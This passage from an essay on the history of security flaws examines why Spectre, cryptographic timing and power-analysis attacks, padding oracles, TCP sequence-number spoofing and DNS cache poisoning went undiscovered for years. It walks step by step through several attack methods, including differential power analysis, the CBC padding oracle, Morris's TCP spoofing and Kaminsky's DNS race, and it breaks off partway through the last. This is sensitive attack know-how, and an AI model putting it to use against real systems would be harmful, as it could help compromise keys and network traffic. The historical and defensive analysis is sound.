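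Yarom and Falkner's attack still relied on the victim's normal work. They mentioned speculative execution as one of several optimisations that could cause false positives, and advised attackers to find ways of filtering these out. Hund and colleagues also listed it among the features that make timing measurements difficult on modern processors. By 2014, specialists in cache attacks knew that speculation could leave traces in the cache, but they treated those traces as noise. These remarks are probably the closest the record before 2017 comes to a first hint of Spectre, though neither describes a danger.

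Most of the remaining findings came in 2016. Daniel Gruss, Anders Fogh and others used the prefetch instruction, which loads data into the cache ahead of time, on kernel addresses and found that the processor again did more work than necessary for a program without permission. Dmitry Evtyushkin and colleagues used the branch predictor to locate the kernel, showing that one program's branches could leak information to another. In December, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) reported that recent Intel processors had no effective way to clear the predictor's state, so one program's history could remain when the next one ran.

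Researchers then had to combine what was known and see that an attacker could mislead the predictor on purpose, and that the forbidden data itself, as well as its location, might reach the instructions that followed. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018) compares such research to mapping unknown country and writes that by the end of 2016 Meltdown was "a single blind spot on the map". Several researchers found Meltdown in 2017.

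### Three lags for one attack class

Jann Horn of Google was the first person known to have demonstrated the attacks. He reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017, according to *When Performance Is Pursued Above All* in Communications of the ACM, and they became public in January 2018. In calendar years, his report came 22 years after the Pentium Pro, 12 years after Percival's paper and 3 years after the conference version of Flush+Reload. Counting to publication instead adds about half a year to each lag.

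Only the 22-year figure is a true discovery lag, because only the Pentium Pro marks the arrival of the feature that makes Spectre possible. The shorter figures measure how long Spectre stayed hidden after some of the tools for finding it existed. An attack class is ripe when all the techniques needed to find it are public. If Spectre became ripe in 2005, experts overlooked it for 12 years, but if it became ripe in 2014, they found it in 3 years, about as long as it took to discover SQL injection after websites began to use databases.

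On purely technical grounds, 2005 is the better date for the first missed chance. Flush+Reload makes Spectre easier but isn't necessary, since Kocher and colleagues describe reading the trace by the older method of watching which data gets pushed out of the cache. Their browser version also works without `clflush`. John Hennessy, a pioneer of processor design and the chairman of Google's parent company, seems to take a similar view. *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 2* (McLellan, 2018) reports that he told a 2018 conference panel that "lots of us missed this problem" for 10 to 15 years, which would put the first missed chance between about 2003 and 2008.

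But someone also has to think of an attack, and the later work made this much more likely. In 2005, researchers had little reason to suspect that discarded instructions could leak secrets. By the end of 2016, several papers had shown processors doing a surprising amount of work on forbidden addresses. Spectre was probably possible to find from 2005 but easy to think of only from about 2016.

Either way, at least ten of the 22 years passed before anyone published a practical way to steal a key through a shared processor cache. Someone looking for Spectre in 1998 would have had to invent that technique too. A lag counted from the enabling feature therefore includes the time before the necessary techniques existed, and it can greatly overstate how long an attack class would stay hidden from people searching with those techniques already available.

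The 1995 start date is also open to question, because neither paper reports a test on a Pentium Pro. Lipp and colleagues demonstrated Meltdown on Intel designs going back to 2010, and the oldest Intel chips in the Spectre tests were from the 2012 Ivy Bridge generation. The missing test matters little for Spectre, because the Pentium Pro had the branch predictor, speculative execution and caches that the attack needs. For Meltdown, 1995 is more of an assumption, since the attack depends on how a particular chip handles a forbidden read. Counting Meltdown from 2010, the earliest demonstrated case, gives a lag of seven years.

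The rule against counting from designs with few users excludes Tomasulo's method, from 1967, as a starting point. Counting from it would give a lag of fifty years, which would be no more informative than dating Rowhammer from the first memory chips.

### Why it took so long

Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) points out that a chip's design team has a handful of people and a few months to find its flaws, while attackers may have twenty years. This helps explain why processors reach the market with flaws, but it makes it more puzzling that attackers apparently needed slightly more than twenty years to find Spectre.

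One of the reasons Fogh gave in a 2018 interview, *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years to Discover Fundamental Chip Flaw*, is that software used to be far easier to attack. He recalled a running joke from around 2000 that anyone who spotted a certain kind of string operation in a program had an attack. Schneier, in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, agrees that the people who could find processor flaws were too busy finding ordinary ones in software.

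The history of the precursors supports this explanation quite well. Hund and colleagues turned to the processor because software makers had adopted new defences, and an attacker who guessed the kernel's location wrongly would usually crash the machine. Much of the work in 2016 had the same aim. Better software security thus led researchers to the part of the processor where Meltdown was later found. But the explanation fits the years before 2005 better than the years after. From 2005 onwards, specialists were examining processors for security flaws, and they still missed Spectre for more than a decade.

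Fogh also said that processors are black boxes. A researcher can read a program's instructions with a disassembler, but has to infer a processor's behaviour from outside. This must have slowed people down. Kocher and colleagues had to experiment to learn how a Haswell chip's predictor identifies a jump, and concluded that it used only 20 bits of the address, where earlier researchers had found 30.

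Secrecy can't be the main reason Spectre stayed hidden for so long. The researchers who found the attacks in 2017 worked outside the chipmakers, and the chip designs were no more open to them than before. The principle of speculative execution was never secret, and Hennessy and others had taught it for years. The chipmakers' own engineers could examine the designs whenever they wanted, yet there is no public evidence that they found Spectre first.

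Low rewards may explain why so few people were looking for such flaws. Fogh told his interviewer that most rewards for reporting one were about $1,000, for work that might well find nothing. That left the research to universities, hobbyists and consultants with other income. Fogh was one of these consultants and did most of his processor research after work. He got more of it done in the summer of 2017, partly because his climbing partner was injured.

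Google, by contrast, set up a team called Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown flaws, and team member Horn found these flaws within three years. One success doesn't prove that more money in 2005 would have produced the same result. Low pay also can't explain why the chipmakers missed the problem, since they had plenty of money and a strong interest in finding it. Intelligence agencies may have known about it earlier. Schneier told Communications of the ACM that nobody knows whether the NSA or another country had used the flaw before 2017.

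In their own accounts, architects mostly blame how they defined a correct processor. Hill and colleagues write that since IBM's System/360 in 1964, a processor has been considered correct if its results comply with a specification called the instruction set architecture. The specification defines what each instruction must do but not how long it may take. This allowed the same software to run on cheap and expensive machines. Designers could also change anything below the specification to gain speed, as long as the results stayed the same. They assumed that an attacker could not observe speculation, and many regarded side channels as a modest concern at most.

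The affected processors did what their specification required. Intel (2018) wrote that the attacks did not imply a processor "working outside its intended functional specification". *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 3* (McLellan, 2018) reports that Mark Hill made the same point to the 2018 panel as a criticism of his own field, saying that the chips implement the definition faithfully and the definition is at fault. Testing against the definition therefore did not help, and neither did customers. Hennessy told the same audience that until a year earlier no customer would have given up performance for security, though he admitted that nobody had asked them.

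This best explains the designers' failure, but others could also have found the attack. Side-channel researchers knew that timing leaks information, but many seem to have shared a milder form of the assumption, since they treated speculation as a nuisance in their measurements. Fogh thinks that most researchers did not believe such a flaw existed. In March 2017 he suggested looking for one to Gruss and Michael Schwarz, who later co-authored both papers. All three were so sceptical that they decided to finish their other projects first.

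The necessary knowledge was also split between two professions. Jon Masters, who was responsible for the repairs at the software company Red Hat, complained to the panel that hardware and software people don't talk to each other, and that programmers treated speculation as a magic black box. Percival, for example, proposed in his paper a change to how processors manage their caches, but added that he lacked the expertise in processor design to judge whether it was practical. According to Schneier, processor designers lacked the expertise to find such attacks.

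The attack had also become more dangerous, and so much more valuable to find. An attacker normally has to run code on the victim's machine, and in 1995 most personal computers ran only programs that their owners had installed. By 2017, browsers ran code from every website their users visited, and cloud companies rented parts of the same server to unrelated customers. Some universities and companies already ran shared computers in 1995, though, so they had reason to worry even then.

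Spectre shows that a design can be unsafe even after experts have used and studied it for twenty years. We can't infer from one case how common such cases are, and it is a poor basis for ranking the causes of the delay, because most of those causes changed at about the same time. Between 2005 and 2017, software became harder to attack, the tools for reading caches improved, more researchers took an interest in processors, and cloud computing spread. Cryptographic protocols allow a partial check on the causes, since their specifications are public and specialists have studied their security from the start. If attack classes stayed hidden for just as long there, closed designs and inattentive engineers can't be the whole explanation.

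## Timing attacks and padding oracles in cryptography

Much of the internet's security came to depend on Diffie-Hellman (1976) and RSA (1977), but both were almost twenty years old before anyone published a way to work out their secret keys from how long the computations took. Specialists had studied the mathematics closely, but the leak came from the computers carrying it out.

### Reading a key from running times

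Diffie-Hellman lets two people agree on a secret over a line that others can tap, and RSA encrypts and signs messages. In both, the owner of a secret key x takes a number y, which an eavesdropper can see, and computes y^x mod n, the remainder after dividing y^x by a public number n. Both systems are secure only if nobody else can work out x.

In practice, x is far too large for a computer to multiply y by itself x times, so the computer works through x in binary. It starts with y and, for each bit after the first, squares the running result, then multiplies by y if the bit is 1. If x is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the running result goes from y to y², y³, y⁶, y¹² and y¹³. Each 1 after the first requires an extra multiplication, so the total time depends on x, which is the key.

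In December 1995, Paul Kocher, later the first author of the Spectre paper, announced in *Timing cryptanalysis of RSA, DH, DSS* that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long computations with them take. This was possible even though the running time seems to reveal only roughly how many ones the key contains. The full method appeared at a conference in 1996, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*. It relies on some multiplications taking longer than others, depending on the numbers involved.

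Suppose the attacker has recorded many values of y, along with the time the victim took for each, and already knows the first 20 bits of the key. For each y, he can repeat the victim's calculation up to that point and see whether multiplying by y next would be slow or fast. If bit 21 is a 1, the victim did that multiplication, so the values of y that make it slow will tend to have longer total times. If bit 21 is a 0, the victim skipped it and there is no such connection. The attacker then moves on to bit 22 with the same recordings. If he gets a bit wrong, his later predictions stop matching the timings, so he knows to go back.

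The timing differences are tiny, so the attacker needs statistics. He subtracts the predicted time for the steps he has guessed from each measured total, then calculates the variance of the remainders. A correct guess lowers the variance by one step's worth, and a wrong guess raises it by the same amount. With 128 steps, a correct first guess leaves 127 units of variance and a wrong one leaves 129.

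Kocher tested this on a 120-megahertz Pentium running a common encryption toolkit. One operation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 235 millionths of a second. With only 250 timings, the correct guess left the smaller variance in 88.5 percent of comparisons, and later bits should be easier to guess than the first ones. His measurements were very accurate, though, and his attacks on a common shortcut in RSA software were still theoretical.

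Adding random delays is a weak defence because the attacker can average them out. In Kocher's example, delays that vary by about a second raise the number of timings needed to break a system from 1,000 to 10 million, but the attack still works. Kocher recommended blinding, in which the computer multiplies the input y by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which number the calculation uses and can't predict which multiplications will be slow. Kocher adapted the technique from a paper that David Chaum had published for a different purpose in 1983, twelve years before the attack.

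### Power use

In June 1998, Kocher announced in *Differential Power Analysis* that a chip's power consumption also reveals its keys. His company had tried the attack on many smartcards, and all were vulnerable. In the simplest version, the attacker plots the current a card draws during a single operation and reads the plot by eye. The plot clearly shows the 16 rounds of DES, the 1977 US encryption standard, and, for some RSA devices, the difference between squaring and multiplying.

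Differential power analysis can find much weaker signals. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. The last round uses 48 of those bits in eight groups of six, and the attacker can work on each group separately.

1. He records the power use and the encrypted output of, say, 1,000 operations.
2. He guesses one group of six bits, for which there are 64 possibilities. Together with each output, the guess predicts one bit that the chip must have handled during the calculation.
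3. He sorts the recordings into two piles according to whether the predicted bit is 0 or 1, averages each pile and subtracts one average from the other.
4. If the guess is wrong, he has in effect sorted the recordings at random and the difference is close to zero throughout. If it is right, there is a spike at the moment when the chip handled that bit.

Guessing eight groups of key bits separately, with 64 possibilities each, takes at most 512 guesses, and the remaining eight bits take at most 256 more. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published the full method in *Differential Power Analysis* in 1999. In one of their measurements, the spike was about 40 millionths of an ampere, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point, but averaging 10,000 recordings made it stand out. They had extracted keys from almost 50 products, and suitable recording equipment cost less than $400.

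Cryptography Research's *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis and Related Attacks* says the company had already spent a year and a half working with smartcard vendors on these attacks, so it must have discovered them by about the start of 1997. The 1996 timing paper had mentioned changes in power consumption as a possible leak, and may be the first public hint of the attacks.

### What the military already knew

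The US military had come across leaking cipher machines more than fifty years earlier. *TEMPEST*, an internal history by the US National Security Agency, describes a Bell Labs researcher testing a machine that encrypted teleprinter messages in 1943. Each time the machine advanced one step, an oscilloscope across the lab registered a spike. He found he could read the original message from the spikes.

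The Army's Signal Corps did not believe this mattered in the field, so Bell's engineers set up in a building in New York about 80 feet from one of the Corps's cipher centres. They recorded signals for an hour and within three or four hours had recovered about 75 percent of the text. Bell then built a shielded machine, but the Corps rejected it because it overheated and was hard to maintain. Commanders were warned to control the area within about 50 feet of their equipment.

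After the war, the staff left and the files were dispersed or destroyed. The CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951 on the same model of machine, reading messages a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Government specialists then tested every other cipher machine they had and found that all of them leaked. By about 1955 they also knew that the voltage on a machine's power line changed with the number of rotors moving inside it. This was an early relative of power analysis, about 43 years before Kocher's announcement, but it was used on motors and rotors, and reading a modern chip also requires averaging measurements.

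The Soviet Union may also have known about electromagnetic leaks. In 1954 it published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, even though motors produce more interference. A careful reader might have taken this as a hint. The American history was secret until 2008, when *Declassified NSA Document Reveals the Secret History of TEMPEST* (Singel, 2008) reported its release. But Kocher, Jaffe and Jun already knew in 1999 that a classified programme against electromagnetic leaks existed.

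This kind of leak was discovered decades before it appeared in the public record. The military record also shows that an organisation can discover an attack class, demonstrate it to sceptics from across a street, and then forget it for about seven years.

### The CBC padding oracle

Many ciphers encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes for AES. A message rarely fills its last block exactly, so the sender adds padding to complete it. In a common scheme, one missing byte is filled with 01, two with 02 02, three with 03 03 03, and so on. The receiver reads the last byte to learn how many bytes to remove.

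Cipher block chaining (CBC) links the blocks of a message. Before encrypting a block, the sender XORs it with the previous encrypted block. XOR compares two values bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The receiver runs the cipher backwards on the block and then XORs the result with the previous encrypted block, which cancels the sender's XOR. This means that anyone who flips a bit in an encrypted block, even without the key, also flips the same bit in the next block of the decrypted message.

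Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed how to turn this into an attack. He presented the attack informally at a conference in 2001 and published the paper in 2002. The attacker needs a server that decrypts what he sends and reveals whether the padding was valid. Cryptographers call such a server an oracle. Suppose the attacker has intercepted an encrypted block and the one before it. Values are in hexadecimal.

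1. He sends the server a block he has made up, followed by the intercepted block. The server decrypts the intercepted block, XORs it with the made-up one, and checks the padding of the result.
2. He tries up to 256 values for the last byte of the made-up block. Nearly all of them produce invalid padding and an error. One makes the result end in 01, which is valid. Suppose that value is 7A.
3. He works backwards. 7A XOR 01 is 7B, so 7B must be the last byte that came out of the cipher, before the XOR. If the real previous block ended in 1E, the last byte of the message is 7B XOR 1E, which is 65, the code for the letter e.
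4. He moves one byte to the left. He sets the last byte of his block to 79, so that the result ends in 02, and tries values for the byte before it until the padding 02 02 is complete.
5. He continues in the same way until he has the whole block.

Each byte takes at most 256 guesses, so a 16-byte block takes at most 4,096, and about half that on average. Searching for the AES key could take 2^128 attempts. At step 2, a result occasionally ends in 02 02 by chance. The attacker can check for this by changing the second-last byte and sending the blocks again.

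The padding oracle attack was harder to use against TLS, the successor to SSL and the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, because a TLS server ended the session after any padding error and the next session used new keys. WTLS, the version for mobile phones, sent its padding warnings unencrypted and kept the session open.

### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA padding

Daniel Bleichenbacher had already attacked RSA in a similar way in 1998. PKCS #1 version 1.5, a widely used standard from 1993, requires a message to start with the bytes 00 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, another 00 and then the data. SSL servers sent an alert when a decrypted message broke this format.

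With RSA, an attacker who has intercepted the encryption of a message m can turn it into the encryption of m × s, for any number s he chooses, without knowing m. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* describes an attack that uses this property. The attacker sends the altered message to the server. If the server accepts the format, he knows that the remainder of m × s after division by the RSA modulus starts with 00 02, which restricts m to certain narrow ranges. With well-chosen values of s, each further acceptance cuts the remaining range roughly in half, until only m is left.

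Bleichenbacher's attack uses most of its queries to get the first few acceptances. A random message starts with 00 02 about once in 65,536 times, and at worst only 18 percent of those also meet the other padding rules, so the server accepts about one in 364,000. The attack needs about three acceptances, or 1.09 million queries. Narrowing the range of possible messages for a 1,024-bit key then takes only about 11,000 more. In Bleichenbacher's tests against a simulated server, the total was between 300,000 and 2 million.

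By 1982, sixteen years before Bleichenbacher's attack, theorists had shown that anyone who could get RSA messages of their choice decrypted could also read other people's messages, and that the last bit of an RSA message is as hard to find as the whole. The second result implied that even partial information was safe, but also that anyone with a device that revealed that one bit could decrypt everything. Bleichenbacher noted that people often considered such attacks a theoretical weakness because they assumed that nobody would give an attacker a decryption device. However, an ordinary web server's error messages revealed enough to serve as one.

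### The returns

SSL and TLS attach a code to each message that shows whether anyone has tampered with it, then add padding, then encrypt everything. The receiver therefore has to decrypt a forged message and process its padding before it can detect the forgery. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, Black and Urtubia (2002) extended Vaudenay's attack to other kinds of padding and argued for encryption with built-in authentication. TLS kept the same order of operations and received a series of patches.

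The obvious patch was to send the same error message for bad padding and a bad authentication code. In 2003, Canvel and colleagues got around this in OpenSSL, the most widely used encryption library, which replied slightly faster when the padding was wrong because it skipped the code check. TLS 1.1 (2006) and TLS 1.2 (2008) therefore told programmers to check the code anyway, as if there were no padding. The standards noted that this left a small timing difference, but their writers did not believe it was large enough to exploit.

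AlFardan and Paterson's *Lucky Thirteen* showed in 2013 that an attacker could use the timing difference to recover a block of text after about 8.4 million sessions. If hostile code in the victim's browser started the sessions, they estimated that the attack would need 8,192 sessions per byte of a login cookie. Every implementation they examined was vulnerable to some version of the attack. Another group independently found effectively the same difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

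POODLE, in 2014, exploited an even older design, SSL 3.0, which was eighteen years old and obsolete. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) notes that many programs still accepted it to stay compatible with old systems. An attacker who interfered with a connection could make both sides fall back to SSL 3.0. ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014) traces POODLE, Lucky Thirteen and Vaudenay's attack to the same mistake of authenticating before encrypting.

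Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack also still worked in 2017, when Böck, Somorovsky and Young scanned the web for vulnerable servers. Their paper, *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (2018), reports the flaw on almost a third of the 100 most popular domains. They demonstrated the attack by signing a message with the private key of Facebook's website. The Pwnie Awards gave them a prize and joked, in *The 2018 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2018), that academics had stopped paying attention to such basic flaws because nobody could still be stupid enough to have them.

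Five years later, *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) reported the timing version of the attack in many common libraries. Against one Python library, the attack took 163,000 queries and about nine hours on an ordinary laptop. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* lists more than thirty affected libraries and programs, including Java and the Linux kernel, with entries as recent as 2025. Only two of the tested implementations that still supported this use of RSA had passed when the list was drawn up.

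### Why a known attack class kept coming back

Designers kept the faulty padding and tried to hide its effects. OAEP, a better padding for RSA, had existed since 1994, four years before Bleichenbacher's attack. TLS never adopted it and kept the old padding until version 1.3 dropped this use of RSA in 2018. Compatibility explains much of this, but it can't explain why the designers of JSON Web Tokens, a format that web services use for logins, still allowed the old padding when they started long after the attack.

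The effects of a padding error are also very hard to hide. A programmer can prevent an SQL injection by changing one query, but to hide a padding error he has to make sure that everything the program does afterwards takes the same time as it would if the padding were valid. Kario suspected a leak in the GnuTLS library but couldn't find the cause until Alexander Sosedkin pointed to a few lines that wrote a debugging message. When Kario tested a version without them, the leak was gone. Other leaks came from general-purpose arithmetic code, written by people who had no reason to think about padding. That code saves time by dropping leading zeros, and the resulting differences were only 30 to 60 billionths of a second.

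Testers then missed these leaks, partly because the usual statistical tests assume that successive timings are independent, and Kario's measurements showed that they aren't. Red Hat attributes his success to thoroughness rather than a new technique. Official certification didn't make up for the weak testing, because the US government's scheme for cryptographic modules requires protection against side channels only at its highest level.

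Maintainers were probably also under less pressure to look for these attacks. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) found that only 27.2 percent of the reported flaws in eight cryptographic libraries were cryptographic, while 37.2 percent involved memory errors. Maintainers with limited time therefore had good reason to worry about buffer overflows first.

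### The lags, and what the proofs left out

Each lag in the table runs from when the design came into wide use to the first public demonstration of the attack. The start date for power analysis, when French banks moved to chip cards, is approximate.

| Attack class | Enabling design and start of wide use | First public hint | First demonstration | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing attacks on RSA and Diffie-Hellman | Key calculations that vary in time, in web browsers and servers (1994) | Before 1995 | 1995 | 1 year |
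| Power analysis | Secret keys on chip cards in customers' hands (about 1992) | 1996 | 1998 | 6 years |
| Bleichenbacher's attack | Servers that report errors in RSA padding (1994) | 1982 | 1998 | 4 years |
| CBC padding oracle | Padding added after the authentication code, in SSL 3.0 (1996) | 1996 | 2001 | 5 years |

A 1996 paper by Steven Bellovin hinted at the CBC attack by using a similar leak against encrypted internet traffic that had no authentication. Kocher wrote that people already knew timing could leak data, but he did not say since when.

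These lags are far shorter than Spectre's 22 years. But counted from when the ciphers were published, the lag is 19 years for the timing attack on Diffie-Hellman and 21 for power analysis of DES. RSA's first big use, according to Kario, was in the Netscape browser of 1994, so for most of that time there were few systems to attack. The longer figures still matter because theorists were studying these ciphers intensively throughout, and the designs were open, yet they did not find the leak.

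The most likely reason is that their work assumed there was no leak. A security proof specifies what an attacker can see and do, then shows that such an attacker can't break the system. In most of these proofs, the attacker could see encrypted messages, and sometimes decrypted ones, but not running times or error messages. Vaudenay gives two examples from 2001. His attack recovered part of the secret key of a new encryption mode that had a proof of security. He also warned that a proof for authenticating before CBC encryption might fail against an attacker with a padding oracle. Neither proof contained an error. Processor architects had similarly left time out of their definition of a correct chip.

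OAEP came with a proof designed to rule out attacks like Bleichenbacher's, but the proof did not protect careless implementations. In 2001, James Manger showed that some programs using OAEP leaked whether the first byte of the decrypted block was zero. His attack uses that leak and needs only about a thousand queries for a 1,024-bit key.

Kocher and colleagues' explanation, in their power analysis paper, was that cipher designers, programmers and hardware engineers each relied on assumptions about the others' work that often nobody checked. Kocher's own career suggests how hard such checking is. He co-authored SSL 3.0, which came out the year after he announced the timing attack and was vulnerable to both Bleichenbacher's attack and POODLE.

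An unexamined assumption explains the original delays in finding these attacks much better than it explains their later return. By 2006, the people writing TLS had examined the timing difference but misjudged its size. Paterson had also helped prove that TLS's construction was secure, provided that decryption never reveals why a message failed. Because the proof stated this condition, he and AlFardan could test real programs against it, and none fully met it.

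## Forged TCP connections and forged DNS answers

Nearly everything on the internet depends on TCP, which carries most data between computers, and on DNS, the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Researchers described ways to forge messages in both within a few years after they came into wide use, about as quickly as they described the cryptographic attacks. But the main remedy came eleven years after the first warning for TCP and nineteen years after the first warning for DNS.

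### How a TCP connection starts

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets. Each packet carries its sender's address, but the sending computer fills in that address, so a forger can write any address. Packets can arrive late or out of order, so TCP numbers the data. Each side of a connection picks an initial sequence number, and the two sides exchange these numbers in a three-step handshake.

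1. The client sends the server its own initial number, say 5,000.
2. The server confirms the 5,000 and sends its own initial number, say 81,000.
3. The client confirms the 81,000, and data can flow.

A forger who gives another computer's address in step 1 doesn't see the server's reply, because it goes to that computer. To complete the handshake, he has to guess the server's number, which is 32 bits long and so has about 4.3 billion possible values.

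TCP's designers meant these numbers to keep data in order and never promised they would keep out intruders. But 4.2BSD, Berkeley's 1983 version of Unix, let each computer keep a list of trusted computers whose users could run commands on it without a password. 4.2BSD recognised trusted computers only by the address on their packets, so a forger's main obstacle was the sequence number.

### Two early warnings

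*A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* (Morris, 1985) showed how small that obstacle was. Robert T. Morris, who later released the 1988 worm, had devised the attack as an intern at Bell Labs, according to *Interview with Steve Bellovin* (Farrow, 2014). 4.2BSD used a single counter for all new connections and added 128 to it every second and 64 after each connection. Suppose server B trusts computer C, and the attacker wants to pose as C.

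1. He floods a port on C with connection requests until its queue is full. Otherwise C would receive B's reply to a connection it never requested, and would tell B to cancel it.
2. He opens an ordinary connection to B under his own address and notes B's number, say 81,000.
3. He immediately sends B a connection request in C's name. B sends its next number, 81,064, to C, which drops the packet.
4. He confirms 81,064 without having seen it, then sends a command.

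The attacker can run commands on B as almost any user but can't see the output. Morris wrote that the scheme worked "fairly reliably", so his report counts as both the first hint and the first demonstration, two years after 4.2BSD came out.

Steven Bellovin, also at Bell Labs, described the attack in an April 1989 journal article, which he later reprinted with commentary as *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*. The TCP specification required the counter to rise about 250,000 times a second, but Bellovin calculated that even systems that obeyed this rule would have been vulnerable. An attacker who could predict the travel time of his packets to within 10 milliseconds would have only 2,500 values to choose from. At five seconds per attempt, he would have a reasonable chance of success in about two hours and near certainty within a day. Bellovin recommended generating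 the numbers with an encryption algorithm instead.

### From the 1994 attack to the remedy

By Bellovin's account, sequence number attacks got little attention outside his paper until the end of 1994. The information was easy to find. Ten days after the worm, a Usenet post by Unix co-creator Dennis Ritchie, *Morris Tech Report* (dmr 1988), had pointed readers to Morris's warning. Bellovin also heard that analysts doing classified work had studied such attacks and judged them infeasible. If so, secret expertise gave no advantage here, although it had with leaking cipher machines.

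On Christmas Day 1994, someone broke into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher in California. The intruder forged addresses and predicted sequence numbers to get into a workstation, then took over an existing connection to another system, as Shimomura (1995) explained in *Technical details of the attack described by Markoff in NYT*. Bellovin attributes the attack to Kevin Mitnick, whom Shimomura then tracked down.

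The *New York Times* reported the attack on 23 January 1995. That morning, Metzger (1995) posted *I would suggest* to a security mailing list, saying where to download Bellovin's 1989 paper and linking to Morris's report. In June, the CERT Coordination Center (1995), which collects reports of break-ins, said it had heard of 170 attacks with forged addresses in a few weeks, most of them successful.

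The main remedy followed in May 1996. TCP uses sequence numbers to reject stray packets from an earlier connection between the same two computers, so picking a random number each time could cause errors. Bellovin (1996), in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, kept the clock and added an offset:

`initial number = clock + F(both addresses, both ports, secret)`

F is a hash function whose result nobody can calculate without the secret. Repeated connections between the same ports on the same two computers get the same offset, so their numbers still rise in order. An attacker who connects from his own address learns only the offset for that connection, which doesn't help him predict the number that B will send to C.

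Bellovin has said that he needed years of thought to find this scheme, so some of the delay came from the difficulty of the problem. But vendors were also slow to use it. According to a 2001 column in Network World, they generally tried to fix the flaw after the 1994 attack but left out Bellovin's further protections. Many added a random amount to the counter for each new connection. Sums of many random amounts cluster around their average, which leaves an attacker far fewer values to try. The 1996 document was only informational, and the scheme did not enter the standards track until *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks* (Gont and Bellovin, 2012) revised it, 27 years after Morris's report.

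### How DNS finds an address

A browser that needs the address of bank.example asks a resolver, a program that the user's internet provider usually runs. The resolver asks name servers, each of which may refer it to another, until it reaches one responsible for bank.example. It then keeps the answer in its cache for a period that the name's owner chooses, perhaps a day. In an attack called cache poisoning, an attacker gets a false address into the cache and can then send all of the provider's customers who look up bank.example to his own computer.

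Paul Mockapetris published the DNS design in 1983 and a revised version in 1987. Most queries and replies travel as single packets without a handshake or a signature. The resolver puts a 16-bit transaction number in each query, so there are 65,536 possible values. It accepts the first reply that has the same number, appears to come from the right name server, and arrives at the port the query was sent from. A port is another 16-bit number, used to identify the program a packet is for.

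An attacker can poison the cache by forging such a reply. In a 1989 paper, Bellovin described forged replies and noted that some resolvers always started their transaction numbers at 0. An attacker can also poison the cache without guessing a transaction number, by running a name server, waiting for a resolver to query it, and adding false records about other people's domain names to a genuine reply.

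### The withheld paper

Bellovin wrote a paper on attacks through DNS, *Using The Domain Name System For System Break-Ins*, and held it back for years because he feared people would use it. Published accounts disagree about when he wrote it. The Internet Society's *DNSSEC History Project* gives 1993, while *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)* (Atkins and Austein, 2004) gives 1990. Bell Labs lists the paper under 1 January 1991, so 1990 is much more likely.

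Some Unix programs looked up the name for a caller's address and let the caller in if that name was on their trusted list. Whoever controlled the address also controlled the answer to that lookup, so an attacker could claim a trusted name. Berkeley's programmers added a second lookup, from the name back to the address, but an attacker could defeat it by poisoning the DNS cache. In the published version, *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins* (1995), Bellovin credits Mockapetris, who designed DNS, with noticing the vulnerability first.

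Bellovin gave the paper to CERT and discussed it with government staff in Washington, but nobody saw an obvious fix. Digital signatures would have helped, but they needed more computing power and larger packets, and patents and US export controls on cryptography restricted their use. Meanwhile, other people learned of the attack. Gene Spafford of Purdue University later wrote that a student of his had fully described cache poisoning in a 1992 master's thesis. Early in 1995, Bellovin found a copy of his paper in a convicted computer criminal's public file archive, and he published it that June.

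By then, attackers were already using such methods. Paul Vixie, who maintained BIND, the most widely used DNS software, wrote in *DNS and BIND Security Issues* (1995) that he and his colleagues had learned of the weaknesses partly by studying successful attacks. Withholding the paper may have prevented other attacks, though nobody can count them. But for some of those five years, criminals knew how to carry out these attacks while most people running name servers had no warning.

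This problem also continued after publication. In July 1997, Eugene Kashpureff, who ran an unofficial registry of internet names called AlterNIC, diverted visitors from the website of InterNIC, the official registry, to his own site as a protest. He had his name servers add false records to their replies, exploiting a weakness in BIND that Vixie had described two years earlier and partly repaired.

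### What Kaminsky added

On 8 July 2008, many vendors jointly released fixes for a DNS attack that the security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found. The next day, Bellovin (2008) wrote in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* that the basic idea "isn't new" and quoted Vixie's 1995 paper. He was right about the guessing, and most of the other parts of the attack were already public too.

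Ptacek (1997) had written in *Thoughts about DNS* that random transaction numbers alone would not stop forged replies, because an attacker could silence the real name server and take his time. He also passed on Tim Newsham's remark that an attacker could probably keep trying. Atkins and Austein had explained in 2004 how to make a resolver look up a chosen name, for instance by sending someone an email with a link to an invisible image. Vixie had written that a false referral could give an attacker control of a whole branch of the name system.

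Caching still limited how often an attacker could try. If the genuine reply for www.bank.example arrived before his forged one, the resolver stored the true address and didn't query for it again until the record expired. Newsham's solution was to flush the cache with junk, but Kaminsky found a much easier way around the limit.

1. The attacker makes the resolver look up a name that doesn't exist, such as 1.bank.example.
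2. Before the genuine reply arrives, he sends forged replies with different transaction numbers. Each refers the resolver to a name server for bank.example and gives the attacker's own address for it.
3. If he loses, he moves on to 2.bank.example. The resolver has never looked up this name, so it has to send a new query, and a new race begins at once.
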